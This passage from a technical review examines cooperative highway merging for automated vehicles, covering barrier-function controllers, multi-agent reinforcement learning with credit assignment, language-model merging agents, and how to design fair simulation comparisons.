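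In a simpler alternative, each vehicle applies only its own barrier conditions. This can prevent collisions but still leave vehicles stuck. Jankovic and Santillo (2020) found in *Collision Avoidance and Liveness of Multi-agent Systems with CBF-based Controllers* that controllers which calculate only their own action often lack liveness, the ability to reach a destination quickly without gridlock or long detours. A controller that also calculates what the other vehicles should do, and corrects those estimates as it observes the other vehicles, performed as well as a central computer.

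Deshpande and Jankovic use this second method in *Decentralized Merging Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, the 2025 study whose vehicles merged without a set order. Each vehicle solves a quadratic program for itself and all nearby vehicles, with a barrier condition for every pair, then carries out only its own part of the solution. For 20 vehicles, the program has 190 barrier conditions, and a laptop solves it in at most 12 milliseconds. Heavy vehicles change speed less because the program penalises their acceleration more.

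If vehicles 2 and 3 are exactly level, such a program can make both slow down together, as in the standoff between two polite vehicles. But that balance is unstable, like a pencil standing on its tip. Let $w$ measure how far the pair is from an exact tie. For two vehicles that know each other's desired speeds, small differences follow

$$\frac{d^2w}{dt^2} = \kappa\,\frac{V}{D}\,w - \kappa\,\frac{dw}{dt}$$

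$V$ combines the two desired speeds (it is the square root of the sum of their squares), $D$ is the minimum distance between the vehicles' centres, and $\kappa$ sets how quickly they respond. The first term pushes the pair further from a tie the further apart they already are. The difference therefore grows as $e^{\sigma t}$, where

$$\sigma = -\frac{\kappa}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa^2}{4} + \kappa\,\frac{V}{D}}$$

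This rate is always positive. In the simulations it was 1.7 per second for average vehicles, so a lead doubles in 0.4 seconds and 10 cm becomes about 3 m in two seconds. A faster instability settles the order sooner, so the vehicles spend less time braking for each other. The opinion-based strategy breaks ties in a similar way, but through the growth of an internal number rather than through the vehicles' movement. Two perfectly matched vehicles could in theory slow down together indefinitely.

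Near-ties still cause delays. In the four-vehicle run that ended with ramp and mainline vehicles alternating, the vehicles in each pair started 10 cm apart at 20 m/s. The researchers report that none fell below 5 m/s, so some may still have slowed severely. In a few runs with very even starting positions, the controller did worse than first in, first out.

The researchers simulated 500 merges with ten vehicles on each road, at 1,100 to 1,200 vehicles an hour per road. Neither method caused a collision. Compared with first in, first out, merging without a set order raised the average speed from 20.9 to 22.1 m/s. On average, the last vehicle also crossed the merging point 1.4 seconds earlier, and energy losses fell by 23%. The energy saving was larger than the time saving partly because first in, first out often made heavy, fast vehicles brake for light, slow ones. Each run had only 20 vehicles,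 so the tests could not show what happens when dense traffic keeps arriving.

In the centralised version of the controller, a newly arrived vehicle sometimes changed the order of the vehicles ahead, especially when sizes and speeds differed widely. A human driver among them might find such a change hard to follow.

### Swapping lanes at an interchange

Jankovic, Deshpande and Ajaykumar (2025), in *Negotiating Highway Interchange Traffic with a Decentralized Instability-Driven CBF-based Algorithm*, let the vehicles steer as well. They modelled a short stretch of road near Ann Arbor, Michigan, where two motorways share a pair of parallel lanes and most vehicles in each lane need to move to the other. The vehicles had 120 m to change lanes, about 5 seconds at their speed. Each lane carried 3,500 vehicles an hour, roughly one every second. About 15% of the vehicles stayed in their lane, and no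 vehicle knew which others wanted to change.

Two vehicles side by side cannot swap lanes until one pulls ahead. The controller penalises both steering and changes of speed. If the penalty on speed changes is high, the vehicles mostly steer away from each other and stay level. If it is low, a small lead grows quickly. The researchers compared a tuning with a fast instability, meaning that a small lead grows fast, a tuning with a slow one, and a third tuning with virtual guard rails, which are curved boundaries in the software that push each vehicle towards its new lane. The guard-rail controller had a very slow instability (0.13 per second at 9 m/s), so a lead would take more than 5 seconds to double.

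Each tuning controlled 16 vehicles in 100 runs from the same random starting positions.

| | Fast instability | Slow instability | Guard rails |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lane changes finished within 120 m | Yes | No | No |
| Average speed | 22.5 m/s | 22.5 m/s | 22.4 m/s |
| Energy lost in braking | 62 Wh/km | 49 Wh/km | 48 Wh/km |
| Largest change in acceleration within 0.1 s | 5.6 m/s² | 3.3 m/s² | 12 m/s² |
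| Changes of more than 2 m/s² within 0.1 s | 11 | 1 | 39 |
| Furthest a vehicle left the road | Never left it | Never left it | 0.5 m |

Only the fast tuning finished every lane change in time. However, it moved vehicles less smoothly than the slow tuning and lost about a quarter more energy through extra braking. The slow tuning might be better on a longer stretch of road. The guard rails offered little benefit, since they pushed vehicles closer together and sometimes forced them to switch from full acceleration to full braking within a tenth of a second.

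The fast tuning needed a radio range of about 80 m. At 50 m, vehicles failed to finish three lane changes in the 100 runs. When messages arrived five times a second instead of ten, every vehicle still changed lanes in time, but the number of sharp changes in acceleration rose from 11 to 90. Under the same conditions, the guard-rail controller brought vehicles close enough to cause a collision.

A swap is easier than a merge in one respect, because every vehicle that changes lanes leaves a space behind and each lane ends up with about as many vehicles as before. If two streams of 3,500 vehicles an hour merged into one lane, that lane would have to carry 7,000 an hour, which no tuning could achieve.

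### What the safety guarantee assumes

The barrier condition can require harder braking than a vehicle is capable of. For example, if the gap is 35 m, vehicle 3 is travelling at 25 m/s and vehicle 2 is travelling at 15 m/s, the first formula requires vehicle 3 to brake at 7.1 m/s². If its limit is 6 m/s², no acceleration satisfies both conditions, so the quadratic program has no solution and the guarantee no longer holds.

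Xu and colleagues showed how this can happen in a simulation with a braking limit of 2 m/s². About three seconds before merging, one vehicle had no permitted acceleration left, and it ended up close enough to risk a crash. When they added a condition that made it brake earlier, it merged at a safe distance. For a vehicle following another in the same lane, the condition keeps its speed relative to the vehicle ahead below the time gap $T$ multiplied by its maximum braking. With a time gap of 1.2 seconds, the vehicle must be less than 7.2 m/s faster than the one ahead if it can brake at 6 m/s², but less than 2.4 m/s faster if it can brake at only 2 m/s².

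Xu and colleagues proved that a solution then always exists if all vehicles share the same braking limit, the controller recalculates often enough, and the vehicles enter the zone at suitable speeds. The last requirement is hard to meet on a ramp, where vehicles are usually slower than on the mainline. In the 400 m example, with vehicle 3 at 25 m/s, vehicle 2 would have to enter at 26.9 m/s or more. The researchers suggest adding a stretch of road before the zone where vehicles can adjust their speeds.

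Other designs build the braking distance into $h$, as Ames and colleagues did for car following. A vehicle that closes the gap at 10 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² uses up 25 m before the speeds match, so its barrier must include that distance. A designer can also make a condition soft, so that the program may violate it but incurs a large penalty. The program then always returns an answer, but that answer may be unsafe. The guard-rail controller and the first-in, first-out controller in the 500-run comparison both used soft conditions.

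For the interchange controller, Jankovic and colleagues proved that a solution always exists if braking has no limit. Their proof uses braking in proportion to speed, which at the merging controller's setting of 0.6 per second would mean 15 m/s² at 25 m/s, more than ordinary car brakes can deliver. A gentler manoeuvre is usually enough, and the program always found one in their simulations, which did limit braking. This is good evidence for the traffic they simulated but does not prove that a solution always exists when braking is limited.

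The guarantee also depends on the vehicle's measurements. In the first example, $h$ was 5 m, so if vehicle 3 overestimated the gap by 5 m, it would have no margin left. The two controllers that do not use a set order get positions and speeds from radio messages. This avoids the problem of blocked views, but the calculation would leave out a human-driven vehicle without a radio unless sensors detected it.

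Other drivers may not respond as the controller predicts. Deshpande and Jankovic tested this by cutting the power of one vehicle in the middle of the traffic, so that it coasted towards a standstill. Collisions occurred in all 100 runs with the centralised controller, which assumes that every vehicle follows the plan, and in 7 of 100 with the decentralised one, which corrected its estimates as the vehicle slowed. At the interchange, they let one vehicle change lanes as if it were alone on the road. In 30 runs with the fast tuning, the other vehicles kept almost all of their safety margin, and only one lane change was unfinished. These results are encouraging for mixed traffic, but the remaining collisions show that a barrier function does not replace emergency braking.

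Some researchers include the other driver's behaviour in the barrier. *Safe Optimal Interactions Between Automated and Human-Driven Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2023) estimates in real time how a human driver controls the vehicle and adds the estimate to the safety conditions. Quan, Falcone and Sjöberg (2026) account for how neighbouring vehicles react when an AV changes lanes. This could let vehicle 2 use a gap that a more cautious controller would reject, but if vehicle 3 did not react as predicted, vehicle 2 would have less room than calculated.

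### Which designs can use a lane change

Most of these controllers treat each vehicle as if it ran on rails, so a helper can only adjust its speed.

| Design | Who sets the order | How a mainline vehicle can make room |
|---|---|---|
| *Decentralized On-Ramp Merging Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles* | Coordinator, first in, first out | Speed only |
| Xu and colleagues | Coordinator, first in, first out | Speed only |
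| Sabouni and colleagues | Coordinator, rearranged for safety | Speed only |
| Deshpande and Jankovic | Nobody | Speed only |
| Jankovic and colleagues | Nobody | Speed and steering, but each vehicle's target lane is fixed |
| *Decentralized Optimal Control in Multi-lane Merging for Connected and Automated Vehicles* | Coordinator, first in, first out for each exit lane | Speed, or a move to the next lane |

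In the multi-lane design, all vehicles are automated. A vehicle in the lane nearest the ramp chooses its exit lane as it enters the control zone, and moves to the next lane if fewer vehicles are queuing for it. The researchers chose this rule because comparing the two lanes by full optimisation would take too long. In earlier work on a single-lane merge, a similar calculation took 3 to 30 seconds.

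The vehicle then changes lanes as late as possible, or as soon as the vehicle ahead would force it to slow down. Vehicle 1 might therefore leave a space for vehicle 2, but only by coincidence, because the rule counts the vehicles in each queue and does not account for where vehicle 2 needs room. At the interchange, vehicles steer around one another but change lanes only to reach their own exit. To make a courtesy lane change, vehicle 1 would need another rule that changed its target lane when vehicle 2 needed its place.

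## Training one policy for many vehicles

None of the fixed controllers has a rule for when vehicle 1 should leave its lane to make room for vehicle 2. Such a rule is hard to write by hand because the right choice depends on the next lane, what vehicle 3 does and how soon vehicle 2 needs the space. Reinforcement learning can learn one from many simulated merges, but several vehicles must then learn at once, each sees only part of the traffic, and they all share one result.

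### Central training with decentralised use

If each vehicle learns by itself, it treats the others as part of its environment. The others are learning too, so moving over may work for vehicle 1 early in training and fail later, once vehicle 3's policy has changed. A single computer that chooses for every vehicle avoids this problem but has too many combinations of actions to consider. With six actions each, three vehicles have 216 joint actions and 16 vehicles have 2.8 trillion.

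The usual compromise is to train the vehicles together and let them drive separately. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) uses two networks. The actor is the vehicle's policy, and the critic estimates future reward. Training makes an action more likely if its result is better than the critic's estimate. The critic is used only during training, which takes place in a simulator, so it can receive the state of the whole road.

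Giving the critic information that a vehicle lacks helps training distinguish bad decisions from bad luck. Suppose vehicle 3 brakes to open a gap for vehicle 2, but a truck that vehicle 3 cannot see takes it. A critic that receives the truck's position already predicts a poor result, so training does not penalise the braking. On the road, vehicle 3 drives without the critic and still cannot see the truck.

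Most of these systems also share parameters, so every AV runs a copy of the same network. Each AV's experience improves the shared policy, and an AV that arrives later needs no training of its own. Foerster and colleagues gave each copy an identity number to help the copies act differently. This works for a fixed team but not on a motorway, where new vehicles keep arriving.

### Whose action earned the reward

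When all vehicles receive the same reward, a vehicle can earn it without contributing. *Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) calls this laziness. Credit assignment means working out how much each vehicle's action contributed.

In the two-helper game, a merge adds 4 to the result and each act of help subtracts 1. Early in training, vehicles 1 and 3 each help half the time, and the average result is 2. The simplest training signal is the result minus this average. Every vehicle receives this signal, including vehicle 4, which is a kilometre upstream and has no influence on the merge.

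Foerster and colleagues replace the common average with a separate baseline for each vehicle. Their method is called COMA, short for "counterfactual multi-agent". The critic estimates the value $Q$ of the joint action that the vehicles took. It then estimates what the value would have been for each action vehicle $i$ could have chosen, with everyone else's action unchanged, and averages these values by how likely vehicle $i$ was to choose each action. Vehicle $i$'s credit is the difference:

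$$A_i = Q(s, a) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid o_i)\, Q\big(s, (a_{-i}, a_i')\big)$$

$a_{-i}$ denotes the other vehicles' actions. If vehicle 1 moves over and vehicle 3 holds its speed, the value is 3. If vehicle 1 had stayed in its lane, the value would have been 0, so its baseline is 1.5 and its credit is +1.5. If vehicle 3 had also slowed down when vehicle 1 moved over, the value would have been 2, so vehicle 3's baseline is 2.5 and it receives +0.5 for not slowing down unnecessarily.

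| What happens | Result | Common signal | Vehicle 1's credit | Vehicle 3's credit | Vehicle 4's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both help | 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Only vehicle 1 helps | 3 | +1 | +1.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Only vehicle 3 helps | 3 | +1 | +0.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
| Neither helps | 0 | −2 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

When both vehicles help, the common signal is zero, so neither learns that one of them helped unnecessarily, whereas COMA gives both actions a slightly negative signal. For vehicle 4, the common signal is pure noise. Over many merges, the two methods push each policy in the same direction because the baselines cancel out on average. COMA does this with less noise, which matters more as the number of vehicles grows. Foerster and colleagues showed this advantage in battles in the computer game StarCraft, not in traffic.

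Credit assignment does not determine which vehicle should help. If both vehicles run the same policy and observe nothing that distinguishes them, each still learns to choose at random, as before, and helps 75% of the time.

Other methods learn how to divide the reward instead of calculating it. In QMIX, every vehicle has its own estimate $Q_i$ of how good each of its actions is, and a mixing network combines these into an estimate for the team:

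$$Q_{\text{team}} = \text{Mix}(Q_1, \dots, Q_N), \qquad \frac{\partial Q_{\text{team}}}{\partial Q_i} \geq 0$$

Because of the condition on the right, an increase in one vehicle's estimate never lowers the team's. If each vehicle picks the action it rates highest, the combined actions therefore have the highest team estimate. But the condition rules out an exact description of the two-helper game. Vehicle 1 should move over if vehicle 3 holds its speed (3 compared with 0) and stay if vehicle 3 slows down (3 compared with 2). No single ranking of vehicle 1's actions fits both cases, unless vehicle 1 can observe vehicle 3's action before choosing.

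Bin Mohaya and Seiler (2026), in *Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control*, applied QMIX to a merge with 16 AVs. Each AV observed only the vehicle ahead and the nearest relevant vehicle on the other road, including their movement over the last second. Training took 56 minutes on a laptop. The trained AVs drove faster and collided less often than vehicles that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, but used slightly more fuel. Without the part of the network that weighs earlier moments, performance broke down within 300 training episodes. The traffic was light, with 16 vehicles spread over 100 seconds, and no vehicle could change lanes, so vehicle 1 could not have made room by moving over.

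A simpler remedy is to share rewards only among neighbouring vehicles. *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic* (2021) gives each AV the average reward of the vehicles around it. This removes most of the noise from distant vehicles, such as vehicle 4. It still does not distinguish vehicle 1's contribution from vehicle 3's, and it leaves out any delay a slowdown causes further back.

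### The study behind the running example

Yan and colleagues trained the automated vehicles centrally with shared policy parameters, but did not assign credit to each vehicle individually. Instead, one signal adjusts the actions of all the vehicles together. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a training algorithm that limits how far the policy can change in each update.

Their simulation describes each vehicle by eight numbers: two for its position, two for its heading, and one each for its speed, turn signal, type and time on the road. The numbers don't include its destination, so an AV can infer where another vehicle is going only from its turn signal. For human-driven vehicles, time on the road is also missing, because the researchers assumed only AVs could record and share it.

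The policy network uses attention, which assigns each vehicle a weight and combines the vehicles' data according to those weights. A mask, which is a table of true and false values, excludes every vehicle outside an AV's sensing range. The computer can therefore calculate all the AVs' actions at once from a single copy of the data, even though each AV's action depends only on vehicles within its range. The mask is based only on distance, so it doesn't exclude a vehicle within range that is hidden behind a truck or a noise barrier. The critic can use data from vehicles at any distance.

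The six actions are two lane changes and four target speeds (0, 33, 66 and 100% of the speed limit). A second mask removes impossible actions, such as a move to the right from the rightmost lane. After choosing a lane change, an AV has 5 seconds to find an opening before the attempt lapses. The target speeds are widely spaced, so with a limit of 25 m/s, vehicle 3 could not aim for the 20 m/s of the earlier slowdown. It would have to aim for 16.5 m/s, then switch its target back to 25 m/s when it had slowed to 20 m/s.

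The reward for each second depends on the vehicles that leave the road section in that second:

$$r_t = \eta_b + \eta_a \sum_{i=1}^{N_t} \tau_i$$

$N_t$ is the number of vehicles that leave, $\tau_i$ is the time each took, and $\eta_a$ and $\eta_b$ are constants the researchers tuned. With a positive $\eta_a$, a vehicle that has waited a long time receives a larger reward when it gets through. *Learning Implicit Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that a system that maximises total traffic may delay some vehicles indefinitely, which the larger reward is meant to prevent. On a busy motorway, those would probably be the vehicles on the ramp.

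A reward that grows with travel time could also encourage delay. Each second of waiting reduces the value of a later reward by 2%, but adds 2.5% to the travel time of a vehicle that has been on the road for 40 seconds. That vehicle would receive slightly more by leaving a second later, and the incentive reverses only when travel time exceeds 49 seconds. Throughput still rose in heavy traffic, so this flaw did not dominate what the AVs learned.

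Earlier systems trained a fixed set of AVs. Some sent each AV back to the entrance after it left, so the other AVs could learn to predict its return. Yan and colleagues treat each AV as one entry in a description of the whole road, and AVs can enter and leave. Only AVs near the bottleneck, on stretches of road the researchers chose by hand, follow the learned policy. The rest follow the simulator's standard driver models.

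The researchers trained separate policies for a ramp, a lane drop and two intersections, with AV shares from 5 to 80%. Each road had 5,000 training episodes of 20 minutes, with randomly varying traffic flow. They trained every policy five times from different random starting points and tested it on 20 further episodes. Training took 2 to 4 hours on a desktop computer.

### Results at the ramp

The table shows results for an input of 4,000 vehicles an hour and a sensing range of 100 m. Throughput is the number of vehicles that leave divided by the number sent in. Waiting time covers only vehicles that had not got through by the end of the episode, and starts when each was due to enter.

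| AV share | Throughput | Average waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| No learned policy | 88.3% | 173.7 s |
| 5% | 88.5% | 169.0 s |
| 10% | 88.8% | 166.3 s |
| 20% | 89.0% | 164.2 s |
| 40% | 89.5% | 153.7 s |
| 80% | 90.5% | 139.0 s |

With an 80% share, waiting falls by a fifth, but throughput rises by only 2.2 percentage points. About 1,330 vehicles enter in 20 minutes at this flow, so roughly 29 more get through. At 3,000 vehicles an hour, where 97.9% get through anyway, the policy does not change throughput.

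Yan and colleagues suggest that the ramp leaves little to improve because vehicles can merge anywhere along the parallel lane. The gains are much larger at the lane drop, where all traffic has to pass through one place. With 2,000 vehicles an hour, throughput there rises from 78.1% to 92.9% when only 5% of vehicles are AVs, and to 99.9% when 40% are. Conventional traffic signals reach 97.8%. The AVs do less well at the three-way intersection. With 2,500 vehicles an hour, they raise throughput from 53.6% to at most 69.1%, while a virtual traffic signal reaches 86.1%.

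More AVs did not always improve the results at the intersections and the lane drop. The researchers attribute this to the number of joint actions, which grows exponentially with the number of AVs. Another possible cause is the training signal, which becomes noisier as more vehicles share it, but the researchers did not test a version that credits each vehicle individually.

The study also does not report how often AVs moved over and how often they slowed down. It therefore shows that a policy with both options can improve traffic, but not how much courtesy lane changes contribute.

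### How far the vehicles needed to see

The researchers repeated the training with a sensing range of 50 m and also trained a central controller in which every AV observes the whole road and exchanges information with the others. The table gives throughput at the ramp with 4,000 vehicles an hour and at the lane drop with 2,000.

| AV share | Ramp: 50 m | Ramp: 100 m | Ramp: full sight | Lane drop: 50 m | Lane drop: 100 m | Lane drop: full sight |
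|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88.5% | 88.5% | 88.6% | 93.2% | 92.9% | 94.1% |
| 10% | 88.6% | 88.8% | 88.8% | 85.3% | 95.1% | 96.2% |
| 20% | 88.8% | 89.0% | 89.2% | 84.7% | 97.6% | 98.9% |
| 40% | 89.7% | 89.5% | 89.7% | 86.7% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| 80% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 82.0% | 99.9% | 99.0% |

At the ramp, the range hardly matters. At the lane drop with a 40% share, the result is 13 percentage points worse with a range of 50 m. Yan and colleagues explain that the speed limit is higher there and vehicles are further apart, so a 50 m range covers fewer of them. At a 5% share, however, the two ranges give almost the same result, so range is not the whole explanation.

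The ramp figures for an 80% share need particular caution because the 50 m, 100 m and full-sight controllers have identical throughput and waiting times at all four traffic levels the researchers tested. Three separately trained controllers would be very unlikely to match on all eight averages if they made real use of different information. They may all have learned the same behaviour, which ignores most of what they observe, or the data may contain an error. In either case, the comparison cannot be used to judge how much better sight contributes at that share.

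Full sight sometimes gave worse results than a range of 100 m, for example at the lane drop with shares of 40% and 80%. The researchers think that distant vehicles add data but little useful information, which makes training harder. They chose the training settings to suit the central controller, so tuning does not explain the difference.

### When the automated vehicles are too cautious

Carmakers may design AVs to drive more cautiously than people. To test the effect, Yan and colleagues made the simulated AVs accept only longer gaps, stopped them from changing lanes to gain speed, and softened their acceleration and braking. They then sent 3,500 vehicles an hour through the ramp scenario.

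Without the cooperative policy, AVs began to queue on the ramp at an AV share of only 5%. Human drivers got past them by forcing mainline vehicles to slow down. As the AV share grew, the queue blocked the whole acceleration lane, and the human drivers were stuck too. At an 80% share, only about 30% of ramp vehicles got through.

With the cooperative policy, that figure roughly tripled. Mainline AVs took slightly longer, and the space they left kept the merging area clear. Cautious AVs still took longer than assertive ones, but by much less than before. This is the study's largest effect at a ramp, and it mostly corrects a problem the AVs caused themselves. The result supports teaching cautious AVs to cooperate, but it does not mean cooperation would triple the capacity of a ramp full of ordinary drivers.

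Yan and colleagues say this gain came without any loss of safety, but their test could not establish that. The learned policy chooses only the manoeuvre, and the simulator carries it out in a way that prevents collisions. An AV that chose a dangerous lane change would wait for an opening, so the policy never learned from a crash. On a road, the policy would need a separate safety layer, such as the barrier functions described earlier, and that layer might block some of the manoeuvres that produced the gains.

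### Treating human drivers and automated vehicles separately

The network in Yan and colleagues' system receives a vehicle's type as one of eight numbers. In *Dual-Interaction-Aware Cooperative Control Strategy for Alleviating Mixed Traffic Congestion* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), each connected AV observes its six closest neighbours and processes the human-driven vehicles and the AVs in separate attention networks. The network for human-driven vehicles uses their recent movements. The one for AVs also uses the decisions they made a moment earlier, which the AVs share by radio. The AVs also share the density and average speed of nearby lanes, so the method depends on communication in a way that Yan and colleagues' does not.

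A similar addition to the critic builds a graph that links every vehicle on the road to its neighbours, and learns how these local encounters affect the traffic as a whole. Fixed rules then check each action before the AV carries it out. They can cancel a lane change, slow the vehicle during one, force it to brake or stop it from accelerating. The AV's next observation includes both the action it chose and the corrected one.

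The reward gives more weight to the vehicles that are doing worst. If vehicle $i$ has an individual reward $r_i$, its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose vehicles 1 and 3 are moving well, with rewards of −0.2, and vehicle 2 is stuck at −1. At the initial temperature of 2, vehicle 2 has 43% of the weight. Over the first half of training, the temperature drops to 0.05, where vehicle 2 has practically all of it. The reward then resembles the maximin rule from the ethics comparison, which looks at whoever is worst off. Starting at the low temperature made training unstable, because the AVs had to solve the hardest situations before they had learned basic coordination.

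Liu and colleagues trained the policy on a 1.3 km simulated road where a quarter of the lanes end at one point and half at another. The simulation had 25 vehicles, 10 of them automated. They then tested the policy on a new road layout with different numbers of vehicles. The table gives average speeds and then the share of safety-critical events, which include collisions, near misses and emergency braking. The simpler variant lacks the improved critic.

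| Test | Human drivers only | Simulator's own cooperative AVs | Simpler variant | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of lanes end; 25 vehicles, 40% AVs | 16.1 m/s; 7.2% | 17.1 m/s; 6.4% | 20.8 m/s; 0% | 19.0 m/s; 0% |
| A quarter of lanes end; 40 vehicles, 20% AVs | 15.0 m/s; 8.0% | 14.5 m/s; 15.0% | 15.6 m/s; 0% | 17.2 m/s; 0% |
| Half of lanes end; 25 vehicles, 40% AVs, more aggressive drivers | 12.7 m/s; 9.2% | 15.0 m/s; 3.2% | 15.3 m/s; 14.0% | 15.9 m/s; 8.0% |
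| Half of lanes end; 40 vehicles, 20% AVs | 8.4 m/s; 19.0% | 10.5 m/s; 16.0% | 10.8 m/s; 23.8% | 12.7 m/s; 8.8% |

The full method does best in the densest traffic, where a local decision affects many others. In the lightest test in the table, the simpler variant is almost 2 m/s faster and just as safe, so the extra critic is not always worth having. The gains in safety also vary. With aggressive drivers and half the lanes closed, the simulator's own AVs had fewer than half as many safety-critical events as the full method. In another test with half the lanes closed and 30 vehicles, the full method was 55% faster than traffic with only human drivers, but both had the same rate of safety-critical events, 20%.

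A run with at most 40 vehicles is too short to show whether a queue would build up over an hour, and the study did not include a ramp.

### Credit for helping and responsibility for risk

*CARGO* also addresses credit assignment, but at a ramp. It rewards an AV for causing another AV to do something useful. The credit has two factors: how much the first AV's action changed the probability of what the second AV did next, and how much better the second AV's action was for the team than its usual choice.

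Suppose vehicle 3 brakes and vehicle 2 then merges. If the braking raised the probability of that merge from 0.3 to 0.6, the influence is $\ln(0.6/0.3) = 0.69$. If merging was worth 2 more than vehicle 2's average action, vehicle 3 earns a bonus of about 1.4, reduced a little if the estimate is uncertain. If the braking did not change the probability of the merge, the bonus is zero. A vehicle that provokes a harmful action receives a penalty.

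The method assigns responsibility for danger separately. For each action an AV might have taken, a predictive model generates eight possible futures, and the action's risk is the average of the worst two. An AV is responsible for the risk it could have avoided by acting more safely, and training applies the strongest corrections to the most responsible AVs. These calculations are needed only during training, so on the road each AV uses only its policy and its own observations.

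In the densest of three simulated settings, four or five connected AVs shared a short motorway section with as many human-driven vehicles. A run counted as a success only if every ramp vehicle merged and no vehicles collided. *CARGO* succeeded in 31.0% of runs, compared with 18.7% for the best alternative. It had collisions in 4.7% of runs, compared with 10.7% for the safest alternative. In nearly two-thirds of its runs, no vehicles collided but at least one failed to merge. In the lightest traffic, it succeeded in 88% of runs.

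In dense traffic, the bonus for helping improved success only in combination with the safety corrections. Without the bonus, success fell to 2.3%, below the 12.3% achieved by MAPPO, the multi-vehicle version of PPO that *CARGO* builds on, with none of the additions. With the bonus but without the corrections, success was 11.0%, no better than MAPPO alone. One plausible reason is that AVs under pressure to avoid risk stop making room unless they are rewarded for it.

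*Z-Merge* (2025) gives automated vehicles roadside data about traffic in each zone. *World-Model-Guided Plan Search for Cooperative Mixed-Traffic Control at Bottlenecks* (2026) uses a learned traffic model to search for joint plans at a lane drop.

### Merging agents built on language models

A few researchers have tried replacing the trained driving policy with a large language model. In *AgentsCoMerge* (2024), Hu, Fang and colleagues let AVs describe the traffic in words, exchange messages near the ramp and write out a decision and a path. They trained Qwen-7B, a fairly small model, partly on written explanations of its own mistakes.

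In a simulated merge onto a three-lane road, the specialised model had a driving score of 79.4, which combines safety, comfort and efficiency. Its score fell to 71.5 when the vehicles could not exchange messages. GPT-4, the best of nine general-purpose models, scored 77.9. The small lead over GPT-4 is weak evidence of how the specialised model would compare with current models, which are far more capable, and the driving test did not include a conventional learned policy or a fixed controller. Several of the general-purpose models were safer. Claude 3 Opus had a perfect safety score of 1, compared with 0.925 for the specialised model, but drove much more slowly.

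Later designs give language models a narrower role. In *CoLMDriver* (2025), the language model negotiates with other vehicles while a separate planner works out the path. *A Cascading Cooperative Multi-agent Framework for On-ramp Merging Control* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to control individual vehicles, and language models to coordinate groups and refine the reward. In *CoopReflect* (2025), the models write down lessons after simulated merges, such as noticing merging vehicles early and making space promptly. This work supports using language to negotiate and to improve training, but it offers much less support for letting a language model control a merge directly, where vehicle 2 has about 8 seconds in the acceleration lane and the other vehicles may not be able to exchange messages.

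## Testing whether cooperation works

Researchers have tested almost every design described so far on a different road, in different traffic and against different alternatives, so a 31% success rate in one study may be a better result than 93% in another. A useful test compares several ways of driving in the same traffic and counts the delay to every vehicle the merge affects, including those still waiting to enter the road.

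### Choosing the comparisons

A study of cooperative merging usually needs more than one baseline. A comparison with human-only traffic shows whether AVs help at all, and a comparison with AVs that don't cooperate shows how much of the change comes from cooperation. Without the second comparison, researchers could credit cooperation with solving a problem that the AVs had created, such as the one caused by cautious AVs in Yan and colleagues' ramp simulation. A comparison with a simple fixed rule, such as having vehicle 3 always slow down by 5 m/s, shows whether a more elaborate method improves results enough to justify its complexity.

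Each method should also face the same traffic. Delay varies a great deal from run to run because vehicles arrive at random, and this variation can hide a real difference between two methods. If $A$ and $B$ are the delays under two methods, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B) = \operatorname{Var}(A) + \operatorname{Var}(B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)$$

When both methods face the same arrivals, they usually do badly in the same runs. This makes the covariance of their results positive, so the difference between them varies less than it would with independent arrivals.

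*World-Model-Guided Plan Search for Cooperative Mixed-Traffic Control at Bottlenecks* shows how much it can help to compare plans under matching traffic conditions. The study tested two sets of plans for a lane drop, one written by people and one found by a computer, on the same 192 traffic patterns. Delay averaged 30,977 vehicle-seconds per run with the written plans and 29,790 with the computer's plans (a vehicle-second is one second of delay to one vehicle). If the runs are treated as separate samples, the averages differ by about 1,190 vehicle-seconds, give or take 1,470, so the true difference could be zero. Pairing the runs by traffic pattern puts the reduction in delay from the computer's plans between 382 and 2,000 vehicle-seconds. Without pairing, the researchers would have needed about 640 runs of each set for the same precision.

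Tests need to vary the AV share because it determines how often a helper is in the right place. If each vehicle is automated with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of vehicles 1 and 3 is an AV is $1-(1-p)^2$. That is 10% at a 5% share, 36% at 20% and 84% at 60%. Tests also need to vary demand, because vehicle 2 finds a gap without help in light traffic, and no vehicle can make enough room when demand is far above capacity. Cooperation therefore helps most somewhere in between. In Yan and colleagues' simulation, for instance, cooperation changed nothing at 3,000 vehicles an hour.

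### What to measure

No single measure is enough, because each can improve while something else gets worse.

| Measure | Definition | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Total delay | Time that all vehicles lose, including those waiting to enter | A large loss to one group |
| Throughput | Vehicles that leave the road section | How long they took |
| Collision rate | Share of vehicles, or of runs, with a collision | Near misses and hard braking |
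| Failed merges | Share of ramp vehicles that crash, stop or never get in | Delay on the mainline |
| Cost to each group | Change in average delay for each lane, for AVs and for human drivers | Individuals who lose far more than the average |

Vehicles waiting to enter are easy to overlook. When a queue reaches the start of a simulated road, the simulator holds new vehicles outside it, and an average over the vehicles on the road leaves them out. The plan-search study includes them by defining total delay as

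$$J = \sum_t \left[\,\sum_i \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{v_i}{v_{\text{lim}}}\right) + N_{\text{wait}}\right]\Delta t$$

Here $v_i$ is the speed of vehicle $i$, $v_{\text{lim}}$ is the speed limit, $N_{\text{wait}}$ is the number of vehicles waiting outside and $\Delta t$ is the length of a time step. With a limit of 31.3 m/s, a vehicle adds 2 vehicle-seconds if it drives at 25 m/s for ten seconds, and 10 if it spends that time waiting to enter.

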